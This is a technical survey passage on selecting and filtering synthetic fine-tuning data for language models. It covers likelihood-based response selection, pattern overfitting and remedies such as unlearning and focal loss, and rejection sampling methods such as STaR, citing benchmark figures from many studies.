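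The controlled experiment has no random selection of the same size from the same pool, so it can't show how much of the gain came from likelihood and how much from mixing six generators. A larger experiment does. It used 350,400 prompts shared by the training data for Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, another open model, and kept one response per prompt:

| Student | Least likely response | Random response | Most likely response |
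|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.8 | 32.8 | 35.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5 | 28.1 | 31.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.6 | 46.1 | 48.6 |

The published table labels the least likely responses "Highest", apparently by mistake, since the accompanying text describes a lowest-probability baseline that appears nowhere else. If so, the selection methods rank in the same order for all three students, and selecting by likelihood scores about 2.5 to 4 points higher than random selection. That gain is useful for a method that takes so little compute, though it is much smaller than the headline figures.

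Zhang, Dai and Peng argue that familiar responses help because they change the pretrained model less. Their measurements offer little support for this, since the students' weights moved almost as far with the most likely responses as with the least likely ones, a difference of under half a percent. The closest possible data also did not give the best results. Base models trained on solutions written by an already tuned copy of the same model did 4 to 7 points worse than those trained on UltraInteract's original responses, which they attribute to a loss of variety.

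### When equal likelihood had opposite effects

Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, had base models generate text with no prompt, starting only from the marker that begins a document. They then trained a student model on about 5 million tokens of this text for 40 passes, with a very low learning rate and no filter for quality or correctness.

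Training Qwen2.5-0.5B on its own text improved its reasoning, maths and code, and the same amount of ordinary public text didn't produce these gains. Some of them faded, including the largest improvement on grade-school maths, which appeared early. Similarity to the test questions didn't explain that improvement, because training only on samples below a similarity threshold worked just as well as training only on those above it.

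The researchers then gave the same student text from other models. The student's own text helped most, followed by text from Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model from the same generation. Text from Qwen3-8B helped less, although Qwen3-8B is the stronger model. Text from Llama-3.2-1B ranked last and often made the student worse.

Average likelihood didn't account for this ranking. The student gave its own text an average negative log-likelihood of 9.10 nats per token and Llama's text 9.01, so it assigned Llama's a very slightly higher likelihood. But training on its own text improved the student's reasoning, while training on Llama's left it about the same or made it worse. With Llama as the student, the averages were also nearly equal, 8.88 for its own text and 8.93 for Qwen's, and the effects again differed.

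These near-ties occurred only when the researchers sampled at a temperature of 1.25, which makes unlikely tokens more common. At lower temperatures the student assigned higher probability to its own text, as expected. An average of 9.1 nats corresponds to a perplexity of about 9,000, so the text was close to random. The answers in the familiarity experiments had perplexities between about 2 and 11, so a near-tie at 9,000 is weak evidence about choosing between two readable answers.

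Two sources can also have the same average loss but differ in how well they fit the student, because average loss includes the source's entropy as well as its KL divergence from the student. A high sampling temperature raises the entropy of every source. Alemohammad and colleagues didn't separate the two terms. They could have estimated each source's entropy by scoring its corpus under the model that wrote it, at the sampling temperature, and subtracted that from the average loss.

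They suggest instead that training on text from related models updates the student in more useful directions, which they call compatibility, but they did not measure those directions. Until someone does, developers can't calculate compatibility in advance, so the practical advice is to try sources from the student's own lineage first.

Even that advice may not apply to every model. The main student models had only 0.5 and 1 billion weights, and the gains depended on the model family. Training Llama-3.2-1B on its own text did not improve its maths and made it worse at code. It improved modestly on multiple-choice comprehension, but ordinary public text often did as well. Alemohammad and colleagues warn against treating their ranking of sources as universal.

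Researchers gave models from Pythia, a family with documented pretraining data, the first 50 tokens of 40,000 passages and counted how many each model completed word for word. After training on its own unprompted text, Pythia-6.9B completed about 34 passages of ordinary prose, down from about 540, and its recall of code fell by roughly half. Its scores on common-sense and science questions rose slightly. With a learning rate ten times lower, neither its recall nor its scores changed much. These results suggest that the gains didn't come from rehearsing memorised text, though exact completion is a narrow test of what a model still remembers.

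### Why the findings differ

Both results can be true because GRAPE selects among answers to the same prompt, while the unprompted corpora had no questions in common. In the controlled experiment, GRAPE's candidate answers had also passed a correctness check, so they share most of their content, and likelihood mainly separates ways of explaining it. The averages for the unprompted corpora reflected a mix of subject matter, style and randomness.

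The missing prompts aren't the whole explanation, however. *The Signal is in the Steps* (Just, Ko and Jia, 2025) tested likelihood on long, correct solutions to shared maths problems. It worked when the solutions came from a single teacher: a 7B student scored 38.2% after training on the most likely third of QwQ-32B's solutions and 32.0% after training on the least likely third. It failed across several teachers. Qwen3-32B's solutions had the highest average likelihood but produced the worst students, while QwQ-32B's produced the best. A 32B student trained on the most likely of three teachers' solutions to each of 817 problems scored 63.2%, slightly below the 65.1% it reached with random choices.

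They trace much of the problem to repetition. In one solution the answer 177 appears three times, and the student gave its last digit a probability of 16% the first time, 90% the second and 99.99% the third. The later copies add nothing to the reasoning but raise the average, just as the padding raised B's score. Qwen3-32B was the most repetitive of the three teachers.

Their remedy is to split a solution into $n$ steps $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and score each with only the prompt and the previous $k$ steps in view:

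$$\text{local score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{|s_i|}\log p_\theta(s_i \mid x, s_{i-k}, \dots, s_{i-1})$$

Here $|s_i|$ is the number of tokens in a step. Every step has equal weight, and a step gets less credit for copying something far back in the solution. Choosing by this score raised the 32B student to 72.6%. The score also ranked the teachers correctly, and 200 prompts gave the same ranking as all 817. But the method needs a separate pass for each step, and it can miss a late step that contradicts an early one.

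Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Weeks to Hours*, found a way to compare teachers that takes less compute. They asked each teacher to restate a set of problems in at most 100 tokens and measured the untuned student's loss on the restatements. When all the teachers answered the same 1,000 questions, those with the lowest average loss on their restatements produced the best students. This fits the repetition account well, because short restatements keep the content fixed and give a model little room to repeat itself.

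### Familiar but uninformative answers

Even without repetition, a response the student could easily have written may teach it little. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained five students on maths solutions from each of 11 teachers. Qwen2.5-7B did best with solutions of intermediate familiarity, as measured by average loss. The most familiar solutions, from Magistral-Small, had a loss of 0.55 and gave a score of 47.6. Solutions from Qwen3-8B had a loss of 0.65 and gave 52.0, while those from GPT-OSS-20B had a loss of 1.36 and gave only 42.7.

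Their alternative adds each token's rank, which is 1 for the student's top choice, 2 for its next choice, and so on:

$$\text{rank-surprisal ratio} = \frac{\sum_t \min(\text{rank}_t, 100)}{-\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

A low ratio is better. It picks out responses whose tokens have a low probability but are still among the student's leading options. A token with a probability of 10%, for example, might be the student's second choice or its eighth, and the ratio favours the second choice. Yang and colleagues pooled 33 solutions to each of 5,000 problems and picked one by each method:

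| Student | Random | Most likely | Lowest rank-surprisal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 70.2 | 73.4 | 78.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1 | 23.5 | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.7 | 46.4 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 53.3 | 61.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27.9 | 28.9 | 34.8 |

Likelihood beat chance by about a point for most students, while the ratio beat chance by 6 to 8 points. Across teachers, the ratio's rank correlation with the students' results averaged 0.86, compared with 0.49 for average loss. These figures come from maths alone, and the ratio's correlation is sensitive to the cap on ranks, falling to 0.70 when the cap was lowered from 100 to 50.

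Some researchers instead use gradients, which show how a response would change the student's weights. *In Good GRACEs* (2025) proposes a gradient-based score for choosing teachers and reports that it correlates strongly with results on two maths benchmarks. In Yang and colleagues' wider comparison, the score's correlation averaged 0.59, only slightly better than that of plain likelihood, and gradients require more computation.

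### What a likelihood score can decide

The evidence for using the student model's likelihood to measure fit is strongest when comparing several correct answers that one model wrote to the same prompt. A developer can also use likelihood to identify a source whose responses are very unlikely under the student model, such as GPT-OSS-20B for the 7B Qwen student. When comparing responses from several teachers, scoring short restatements or scoring step by step is safer than averaging likelihood over a long response.

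Likelihood doesn't measure whether an answer is right. When Just and colleagues scored the sentence "1+1 is 3, so the answer is 3", the model gave the first "3" a probability of 4.9% and the second 97.7%. A wrong answer that repeats itself can therefore score well, so answers have to be checked for correctness before their likelihoods are compared.

The score also favours bland answers, which matters most for open-ended requests whose answers can't be checked automatically. Suppose a user describes two job offers and asks which to take. An answer could say that both have advantages and that the choice depends on the user's priorities, and it would score well because almost all its words are predictable. A better answer might work out the difference in pay after rent, but those figures would lower its score. A developer can reduce this bias by having a person or another model remove unhelpful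 answers before comparing likelihoods. The score also treats each response separately, so it won't reveal a phrase that recurs across the dataset.

Developers also shouldn't use the untuned student's loss to decide which prompts to keep. Some prompts call for less predictable answers, and Jin and colleagues found that this loss was a poor guide to a problem's difficulty. Even a good measure of difficulty wouldn't be enough to make the choice, because the best level can depend on the amount of data. *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured difficulty by the length of the worked solution. Removing the hardest tenth of the examples helped when the training set was small and hurt when it was large, while removing the easiest tenth helped only in large sets. The student needed many examples to learn the hard problems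 well enough to solve new ones like them, and with that many, it gained little more from easy problems.

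## Pattern overfitting: how to find it and correct it

A student overfits to a pattern when it learns to use a format, phrasing or structure common in its training data even where that pattern doesn't belong. If nearly every training response ends with a summary, the student may add one to a one-line answer, or after the user has asked for none. Any uniform dataset can cause this, but the risk is higher with synthetic data because a single model may write every response, often from a single prompt template.

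### Why the student learns repeated patterns first

Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 training responses close with a paragraph that begins "In summary", and the untuned student gives that opening a probability of 2%. Counting the phrase as one token, each occurrence adds 3.9 nats to the loss. If the student raises the probability to 90% on every prompt, the loss on this token falls to 0.1 nats for each of the 9,000 responses and rises to 2.3 nats for each of the others. The total falls from about 35,200 nats to about 3,250. Learning a fact that appears in one response can reduce the total by only a few nats. The gradient updates towards "In summary" also point the same way in every batch, so they add up from the start of training, while the updates from the content vary with the subject.

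The student could lower its loss further by learning which requests call for a summary, but only if something in the prompts indicates this. If no prompt in the dataset asks for an answer without a summary, learning to follow such a request would not lower the loss.

Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, confirmed across several model families that SFT narrows the range of what a model writes. They attribute this to the model neglecting patterns that are uncommon in the training data and forgetting some of its prior knowledge.

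### Signs in the data and in the tuned model

Before training, a developer can count how often each opening, heading and phrase recurs across the dataset. Some phrases are common in any good answer, so the counts need a baseline. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, looked for overused phrases in models' fiction by dividing a phrase's frequency in the models' text by its frequency in human text:

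$$\rho(\text{phrase}) = \frac{f_{\text{model}}(\text{phrase})}{f_{\text{human}}(\text{phrase})}$$

In 2,000 pieces written by Gemma-3-12B, the name "Elara" appeared about 85,000 times as often as in human writing. Overused phrases were similar within a model family but differed between families. A teacher from the student's own family is therefore likely to reinforce phrases the student already overuses, while one from another family is likely to introduce new ones.

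For instruction data, the untuned student's own responses to the same prompts make a better baseline than human fiction. If 38% of the teacher's responses open with "Great question" and 0.8% of the student's do, the teacher uses the opening 47.5 times as often. After training, a developer can repeat the count on kinds of request that the dataset didn't cover. If the phrase has become more common there too, the student has learned it as a general habit.

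A more direct check is to ask the tuned model to break the pattern. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) contains 1,012 requests that go against the usual conventions of training data, such as giving advice without lists or paragraph breaks. On the English formatting requests, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct scored only 21.7, while the version that reasons before answering scored 57.9. On requests for code without comments, they scored 85.4 and 79.7 respectively, so a model that struggles to break one convention can still break another easily. Because the benchmark compared finished models, a low score doesn't prove that SFT made the model rigid. *When Style Breaks Safety* (2025) compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before and after training on instructions in one style. The training improved its answers to requests in that style but generally made it worse at following instructions in other styles.

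### A small model trained on GPT-4's questions and answers

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Flaws*, called this problem pattern overfitting and proposed a way to reverse it. This group, from the AI company Baichuan and Renmin University of China, is different from the one that wrote *Retaining by Doing*.

They first compared 2,000 samples of question-answer pairs written by GPT-4 with 2,000 samples of ordinary text from web pages, books, papers and code. Words such as "question", "answer" and "summary" were common enough in the synthetic pairs to produce visible peaks in the token counts. The peaks are evidence of a uniform format, but they aren't specific to synthetic data, because question-answer pairs written by people would also contain "question" and "answer" far more often than a novel does.

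Next they took a 2-billion-parameter model they had trained from scratch on a trillion tokens and continued its pretraining on another 300 billion. GPT-4's pairs made up 2% of the new text, or about 6 billion tokens. They then ran the same SFT on the original model and the new one. They measured instruction following with FollowBench, which adds constraints to a request one at a time. Its hard score counts a response only if it satisfies every constraint, while its soft score gives credit for each constraint satisfied.

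| Model | MMLU before SFT | GSM8K before SFT | GSM8K after SFT | FollowBench hard | FollowBench soft | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.08 | 15.09 | 14.33 | 27.58 | 39.95 | 5.45 |
| After 300 billion tokens, 2% synthetic | 47.27 | 16.60 | 22.21 | 24.00 | 38.29 | 5.39 |
| After 300 billion more tokens of ordinary text | 45.82 | 13.42 | 22.37 | 25.22 | 39.60 | 5.43 |
| After unlearning instead | 47.53 | 11.45 | 21.99 | 27.87 | 42.00 | 5.85 |

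The model gained 9 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but after SFT it satisfied all the constraints less often. Chen and colleagues also measured perplexity on two instruction datasets before and after the added pretraining. The values shifted and became less spread out, and the researchers interpreted this as a sign of overfitting. The sign is ambiguous because GPT-4 and other models had written much of both datasets. A model trained on 6 billion tokens of GPT-4's answers should predict similar text more easily, whether or not it has become less flexible.

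### Unlearning the pattern

Unlearning means training a model to forget something specific while keeping the rest. Chen and colleagues trained the affected model on a sum of three losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{replay}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{bias}}$$

The first term applies to a billion tokens of the synthetic pairs and lowers the probability of each token in them:

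$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = -\sum_i \log\bigl(1 - p_\theta(y_i \mid y_{<i})\bigr)$$

The replay term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on non-synthetic text from the earlier training, and it keeps the model practising that text. The last term, which they call bias mitigation, is the KL divergence from the model's original predictions to its current ones on the same ordinary text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bias}} = \sum_i D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p_{\text{orig}}(\cdot \mid y_{<i}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid y_{<i})\bigr)$$

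The usual way to make a model forget is gradient ascent, which reverses the sign of the ordinary loss. The push against a token's score then has strength $1 - p$, so it grows as the token becomes less likely, and the loss can fall without limit. With the forgetting loss above, the strength is $p$, so the push fades as the model forgets, and the loss can't go below zero. The average score on six benchmarks was 32.74 before unlearning, 32.28 after unlearning with the bounded loss, and 19.82 after gradient ascent.

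Unlearning raised the FollowBench hard score from 24.00 to 27.87, slightly above the original model's. Another 300 billion tokens of ordinary text raised it only to 25.22. Unlearning also lowered the base model's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from 16.60 to 11.45. This may be because the loss acts most strongly on tokens the model predicts with confidence, whether they are part of the format, like the word "summary", or part of the content, like routine steps in a correct calculation. After SFT the gap in mathematics nearly disappeared, at 21.99 compared with 22.21, so the model had probably kept most of the underlying skill.

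### How well the experiment supports the diagnosis

The synthetic pairs were part of the pretraining data, and every model then went through SFT on the same instructions, many of them also from GPT-4. The experiment is therefore evidence about how question-answer text affects a base model before instruction tuning. It doesn't compare uniform SFT responses with varied ones, which is the choice most developers face.

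It also lacks the control needed to link the decline to synthetic data. Chen and colleagues trained one model on 40 billion tokens of ordinary text and another on 40 billion tokens that included 2% synthetic pairs. The synthetic pairs raised the benchmark average from 28.66 to 31.07, but the team never ran SFT on these two models or tested how well they followed instructions. The extra pretraining alone might explain part of the fall on FollowBench.

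Some of the differences are also small. The hard score fell by 3.6 points, but the soft score fell by 1.7 and MT-Bench, a ten-point measure of chat quality, by 0.06. After unlearning, the model scored 0.40 higher on MT-Bench than the original model, which had never seen the synthetic pairs. Undoing a 0.06 drop can't produce a gain that large, so either unlearning has some other benefit or these scores, which were published without error bars, vary considerably from run to run.

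A second test gave results in the same direction. After training on 40 billion tokens that included 2% worked solutions to grade-school problems, the hard score after SFT fell from 27.27 to 25.13, and unlearning brought it back to 27.26. The GSM8K score rose from 34.27 to 43.06 and was still 42.00 after unlearning. Several models had written those solutions, so a mixture of generators may not help much when every example is the same kind of task. Both tests used the same 2B model, and Chen and colleagues say they haven't tried the method on much larger ones.

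### Copied tone, length and phrases

*A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (Ghosh, Evuru et al., 2024) studies the SFT stage. It uses "pattern copying" to mean both tone imitation, in which the student reuses words from the training responses, and style imitation, in which the student adopts broader traits such as length and structure.

To find where tuning had changed a model, researchers had the tuned model write a response and ranked each of its tokens among the base model's choices at that point. They called a token "shifted" if it ranked below third. In Llama 2 7B, after full tuning on Alpaca, 81.2% of the words that began with shifted tokens also appeared somewhere in Alpaca. That figure alone is weak evidence of overfitting, because a dataset of 52,000 examples contains most of the common words in English.

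To study invented content, Ghosh and colleagues had human experts mark false or useless phrases in the tuned models' responses and look for related examples in the training data. The experts traced 87% of 1,000 such phrases to examples about similar concepts. One model, asked for the longest and shortest English words, borrowed from training examples about the longest basketball tournament and the smallest atom. For models tuned with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, the experts traced only 13.9% of 500 phrases. The percentages depend on how loosely a reader matches two texts, but that is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

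Long training responses can also lead a model to invent facts. LIMA, a set of about 1,000 carefully chosen examples, contains long, detailed answers, most of them written by people. A model tuned on it often began with correct facts and then made things up to keep going. When Ghosh and colleagues had GPT-4 shorten the LIMA responses, the tuned model became more factual and more helpful, though its answers had less depth. A student can evidently copy a harmful pattern from human experts too, and in this case a synthetic rewrite reduced the damage.

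### Training on the prompt as well

Another way to weaken a pattern is to give the student something else to predict. SFT normally masks the prompt. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, removed the mask and computed the loss over both parts of each example:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IM}} = -\sum_{t:\, x_t \notin T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt followed by the response, and $T$ is the set of template tokens that mark whose turn it is. The loss leaves these tokens out. In datasets with long prompts and short responses, the student now learns from far more text, and the repeated form of the responses accounts for less of the loss.

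The results for Llama 2 7B varied by dataset. The win rates below come from AlpacaEval 1.0, in which GPT-4 compares the model's answers with those of text-davinci-003. The overlap is a BLEU score, which measures shared word sequences. It compares the model's answers to its training prompts with the training responses.

| Training data | Win rate, response loss only | Win rate, prompt loss added | Overlap, response loss only | Overlap, prompt loss added |
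|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA | 33.1 | 32.9 | 18.2 | 17.3 |
| Dolly, 9,000 selected examples | 21.5 | 30.8 | 61.8 | 60.6 |
| Selection for MMLU | 4.4 | 9.8 | 72.4 | 69.2 |
| Selection for BIG-Bench Hard | 36.2 | 44.2 | 61.0 | 53.9 |

Shi and colleagues attribute the gains to less overfitting. Loss on new data supports this explanation. After training on LIMA, the average loss on responses from another dataset was 1.17 with the prompt loss and 1.32 without it. The overlap scores support it less, since the largest gain in win rate came with one of the smallest reductions in overlap. Including the prompt loss helped most with long prompts, short responses and few examples. *When doing supervised fine-tuning on chat data* treats an unmasked prompt as a mistake, and masking the prompt remains the safer default for ordinary chat data with long responses. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss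 on Generalization* (2025) likewise describes full prompt loss as useful when data is scarce but worse on a standard set of benchmarks.

Shi and colleagues also tried a KL penalty for moving away from the base model. When they trained on LIMA, the penalty preserved the average score on 18 older benchmarks, but it also kept the model from learning to follow instructions, and the win rate on the harder AlpacaEval 2.0 fell from 2.58% to 0.06%.

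### Responses from several generators

If each generator has its own habits, mixing responses from several should make any one habit less predictable. Schaffelder and Gatt tested this in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025), using the prompts from Dolly, a set of about 15,000 requests with human-written answers. They tuned two Llama 3.1 chat models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, using LoRA and three passes through the data. The training responses came from a single Llama model, from four models of different families, or from people.

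For the 8B student, the single generator was the student itself, so the experiment also compares a model's own output with other models' output:

| Source of the responses | Perplexity on human text | Variety within a response | Variety across responses | Harmfulness under jailbreaks | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 8.33 | 75.1 | 55.1 | 2.46 | 0.258 |
| The student itself | 11.04 | 73.1 | 53.7 | 3.54 | 0.193 |
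| Four small models | 6.88 | 75.5 | 53.0 | 3.31 | 0.159 |
| People | 4.34 | 76.6 | 52.1 | 3.24 | −0.013 |

After training on its own responses, the student became worse at predicting human text, and the variety of words within a response fell. The four-model mixture avoided both effects. Schaffelder and Gatt drew the student's samples at a temperature of 0.7 and left out the least likely tokens, so the samples were more predictable than the student's full distribution, and training on them taught it the narrower version. In theory, unfiltered samples from the full distribution shouldn't push the student in any consistent direction at first. Narrowing repeated over many generations can lead to model collapse, in which rare outputs disappear.

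However, it didn't increase variety across responses, the measure closest to a repeated pattern. Every kind of tuning lowered that variety for the 8B student. For the 70B student, it fell from 58.4 to 55.1 after training on the student's own responses, but rose to 58.9 with four medium-sized generators and 61.7 with four large ones. These figures come from only 100 responses per model. Variety of meaning hardly changed in any condition.

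The effects on safeguards were less favourable. A judge model rated answers to harmful requests from 1, a refusal or safe answer, to 5, detailed help. When the requests came with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals, every kind of tuning made the 8B student more harmful. On plain harmful requests, the human data raised its score the most, from 1.18 to 3.11, compared with 1.27 after tuning on its own responses and 1.21 after tuning on the mixture. However, models tuned on human data often gave poor answers, while models tuned on synthetic data could still write fluent harmful ones. For the 70B student under jailbreaks, mixing small generators was safer than using one (2.51 versus 3.39), but mixing large generators was more harmful than using one (2.94 versus 2.13).

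Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own writing above other writers' when it acts as a judge. All the datasets reduced self-preference, and the human responses removed it in the 8B model. This matters if a developer plans to use the tuned model to filter later data, because a biased judge would favour the patterns it already has.

Schaffelder and Gatt acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of variety from the effects of the particular models in each mixture. Adding three model families also changes the quality and length of the responses and the safety training behind them.

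### A shortcut that synthetic data did not strengthen

A student can also overfit to a pattern that links the prompt to the answer. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) expected synthetic data to strengthen such shortcuts. They tested this on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Models often predict that the second sentence follows if it uses only words from the first, which is wrong for a pair like "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" and "The judge thanked the lawyer".

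They made six starting models by tuning Llama 2 7B on between zero and 392,000 examples from MultiNLI, a general dataset for this task. A second copy of Llama 2, tuned on the same dataset, wrote new examples, and they trained each starting model further on up to 73,080 of these. They predicted that accuracy would rise on MultiNLI and fall on HANS, a test designed to catch the shortcut, but this clearly happened with only one of the six models. Training on the original data generally helped more, or hurt less, on HANS than training on the generated examples, but the gap was smaller than they expected.

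Their counts help explain why. Among synthetic pairs in which the second sentence followed from the first, 3.9% had complete word overlap, compared with 1.6% in the original data. But overlap predicted the answer almost equally well in both sets. The second sentence followed in 92% of the overlapping synthetic pairs and 90% of the original ones. When Zhang and Pavlick selected synthetic examples so that the second sentence always followed when there was overlap, accuracy on the HANS pairs where overlap was misleading fell towards zero.

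The tuned models only chose labels and wrote no text, so the experiment doesn't test the formatting habits that Chen and colleagues describe. But it shows that a developer can't assume data contains a stronger shortcut just because a model wrote it. Counting how often a feature appears isn't enough either. Measuring how well the feature predicts the answer is more useful.

### Choosing among the remedies

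The most direct remedy is to vary the format and state in each prompt which one to use. If the prompt doesn't state it, the student learns to vary the format at random. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* with Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. A Qwen model trained with fixed names for the four moves solved 98% of ordinary puzzles but none when the prompt renamed the moves, because it kept using the old names. Lin and colleagues then gave the moves random names in each training example and stated them in the prompt. The model trained this way solved 84% to 92% of puzzles with new names and 91% of ordinary ones. It did somewhat worse on larger grids, so varied instructions didn't make it better at the puzzle itself. The equivalent in instruction data is to have some prompts ask for a list, some for plain prose and some for a single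 sentence, with responses that comply.

Using several generators can dilute a phrase that only one overuses, but they may all share a habit, such as writing at length. In Schaffelder and Gatt's data, model responses averaged 243 tokens and human responses 79. Human responses are the best evidence of how people write, but training on them damaged the safeguards most on plain requests, and LIMA shows that they have their own patterns. Including a modest share of human data, with a safety check after training, is easier to justify than replacing the whole dataset.

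Training for fewer epochs can be the wrong response to suspected overfitting on long reasoning. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base for the same number of steps on either 2,500 long solutions repeated eight times or 20,000 solutions seen once. The repeated set gave a higher score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, at 63.4% compared with 59.8%. Eight passes over all 20,000 solutions, with batches eight times as large, gave 68.9%, above the base model's 64.2%. Instruction following fell early in training and then recovered, so a developer who stopped early could mistake an unfinished run for an overfitted one. Response length helped to distinguish the two. It rose sharply at first, fell as the model improved, and rose again when the researchers forced overfitting with 16 passes at a high, constant learning rate. These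 results may not carry over to short answers, for which Shi and colleagues saw general abilities decline over repeated passes.

A developer can also change how much each token counts. Focal loss, which Klypa and Cherednichenko tested for SFT, multiplies the usual loss by $(1-p)^\gamma$, where $p$ is the probability the student gives the token, so tokens it already predicts well count for less. With $\gamma = 2$, the gradient shrinks to less than a hundredth of its usual size for a token the student gives 95% probability, but hardly changes for one it gives 30%. Once the student has learned a stock phrase, further copies have almost no effect. Klypa and Cherednichenko combine this weighting with a method for limiting forgetting, and report more varied output at similar quality.

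If the model already has the habit and retraining is too expensive, removing specific phrases is safer than unlearning whole documents. Paech and colleagues find each place where a model begins an overused phrase and train on that one token, raising the scores of plausible alternatives until they exceed its score by a set margin. A penalty keeps the scores of all other tokens near their original values. On Gemma-3-12B, this removed 83% to 92% of the listed phrases and kept writing quality within 1% of the original. DPO on the same choices removed about 80% and lowered quality by 6 to 15 points. Paech and colleagues' method needs a list of patterns that a program can detect, so it suits stock phrases better than a general habit of ignoring constraints. Chen and colleagues' unlearning is an option for that broader problem, but a developer who tries it should test mathematics as well as instruction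 following. The developer should also train a comparison model on only the replay text, to find out whether the forgetting term causes any gain.

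## Training a model on its own filtered samples

The student's own responses contain few tokens it finds surprising, but they do contain its mistakes. Rejection sampling removes many of those by drawing several responses to each prompt and keeping only the ones that pass a check. The usual procedure is:

1. Collect prompts whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems with known answers or coding tasks with tests.
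2. Sample a fixed number of responses to each prompt from the student.
3. Discard the responses that fail the check.
4. Limit how many responses each prompt contributes.
5. Run SFT on what remains. For another round, sample again from the tuned model.

### From STaR to larger models

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) described an influential early version of this method for language models, the "Self-Taught Reasoner", in *STaR*. They gave GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion weights, a few worked examples and had it reason through each training problem once. They kept the reasoning that led to the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on it, and used the tuned model to generate the next round's data.

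A problem the model never solves adds nothing to the dataset, so progress stops when a round produces no new solutions. Zelikman and colleagues addressed this with a method they called rationalisation. They gave the model the correct answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led to it, and left the hint out of the training prompt. With rationalisation, GPT-J scored 72.5% on a multiple-choice test of common sense, 12.5 points better than when tuned to answer without reasoning and about level with a tuned model 30 times its size. However, a model that already has the answer can reach it by bad reasoning. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, dropped rationalisation after early trials produced many more solutions with correct answers but bad reasoning.

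Singh and colleagues drew 32 solutions per maths problem and 64 per coding problem from Google's PaLM 2 models, kept at most 10 per problem, and retrained the base model every round. The larger model gained 6.3 points on MATH, a set of competition problems. Its own solutions were better training data than human ones, even when each source supplied one solution to each of the same 5,000 or so problems. Three rounds reached 41.9%, while one round with three times as many solutions reached 40.3%. In coding, the second round lowered scores. They suspect overfitting, since they had only 2,342 training problems.

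### What the filter changes

Let $r(x,y)$ be 1 if a response passes the check and 0 if it fails. The student's pass rate on a prompt is then

$$Z(x) = \sum_y p_0(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

where $p_0$ is the student before training. The accepted responses follow the distribution

$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{p_0(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)}{Z(x)}$$

The filtered samples follow the student model's own distribution, restricted to accepted answers. If the student writes one correct solution three times as often as another, the dataset will contain it three times as often, on average.

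The data mismatch is easy to calculate, because $q/p_0$ equals $1/Z$ for every accepted response:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p_0) = \sum_y q(y \mid x) \log \frac{1}{Z(x)} = -\log Z(x)$$

Filtering at a pass rate of 0.9 gives a mismatch of 0.11 nats over the whole response, regardless of its length, and a pass rate of 0.05 gives 3.0 nats. In the earlier three-token example, the teacher's data had a mismatch of 1.61 nats on the first token alone. Of all distributions that contain only accepted answers, the one produced by rejection sampling has the lowest KL divergence from the student, so it is in this sense the smallest change that removes rejected answers.

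The first update also has a simple meaning. If rejected samples count as zero, the average gradient on a prompt is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = \nabla_\theta Z(x)$$

At first, training on the accepted samples directly raises the pass rate, as a basic reinforcement learning method would. The two methods differ once the weights change, because reinforcement learning draws new samples from the updated model while the filtered dataset stays fixed.

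### Why unfiltered samples still move the model

Without a filter, every response counts and the gradient vanishes:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\, \frac{\nabla_\theta p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_\theta(y \mid x)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Raising the probability of one response lowers the others, and over the student's own distribution these effects cancel exactly.

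The gradients from the student's own samples cancel only on average, so a finite batch leaves some noise. The student in the three-token example opens with "The" 70% of the time. In a batch of 32 samples, the share typically differs from 70% by $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 32}$, or about 8 percentage points. The batch then pushes the token's score up or down by about 0.08, compared with a steady push of 0.60 from the teacher's data. A fixed dataset has its own chance imbalances, and each further pass reinforces them. In the extreme case of one response per prompt, the loss is lowest when the student gives that response a probability of 1. Adam, the usual optimiser, also divides its steps by the recent size of the gradients, so small gradients that are mostly noise can still produce large steps.

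After the first update, the student is no longer the model that wrote the data, so even the expected gradient isn't zero.

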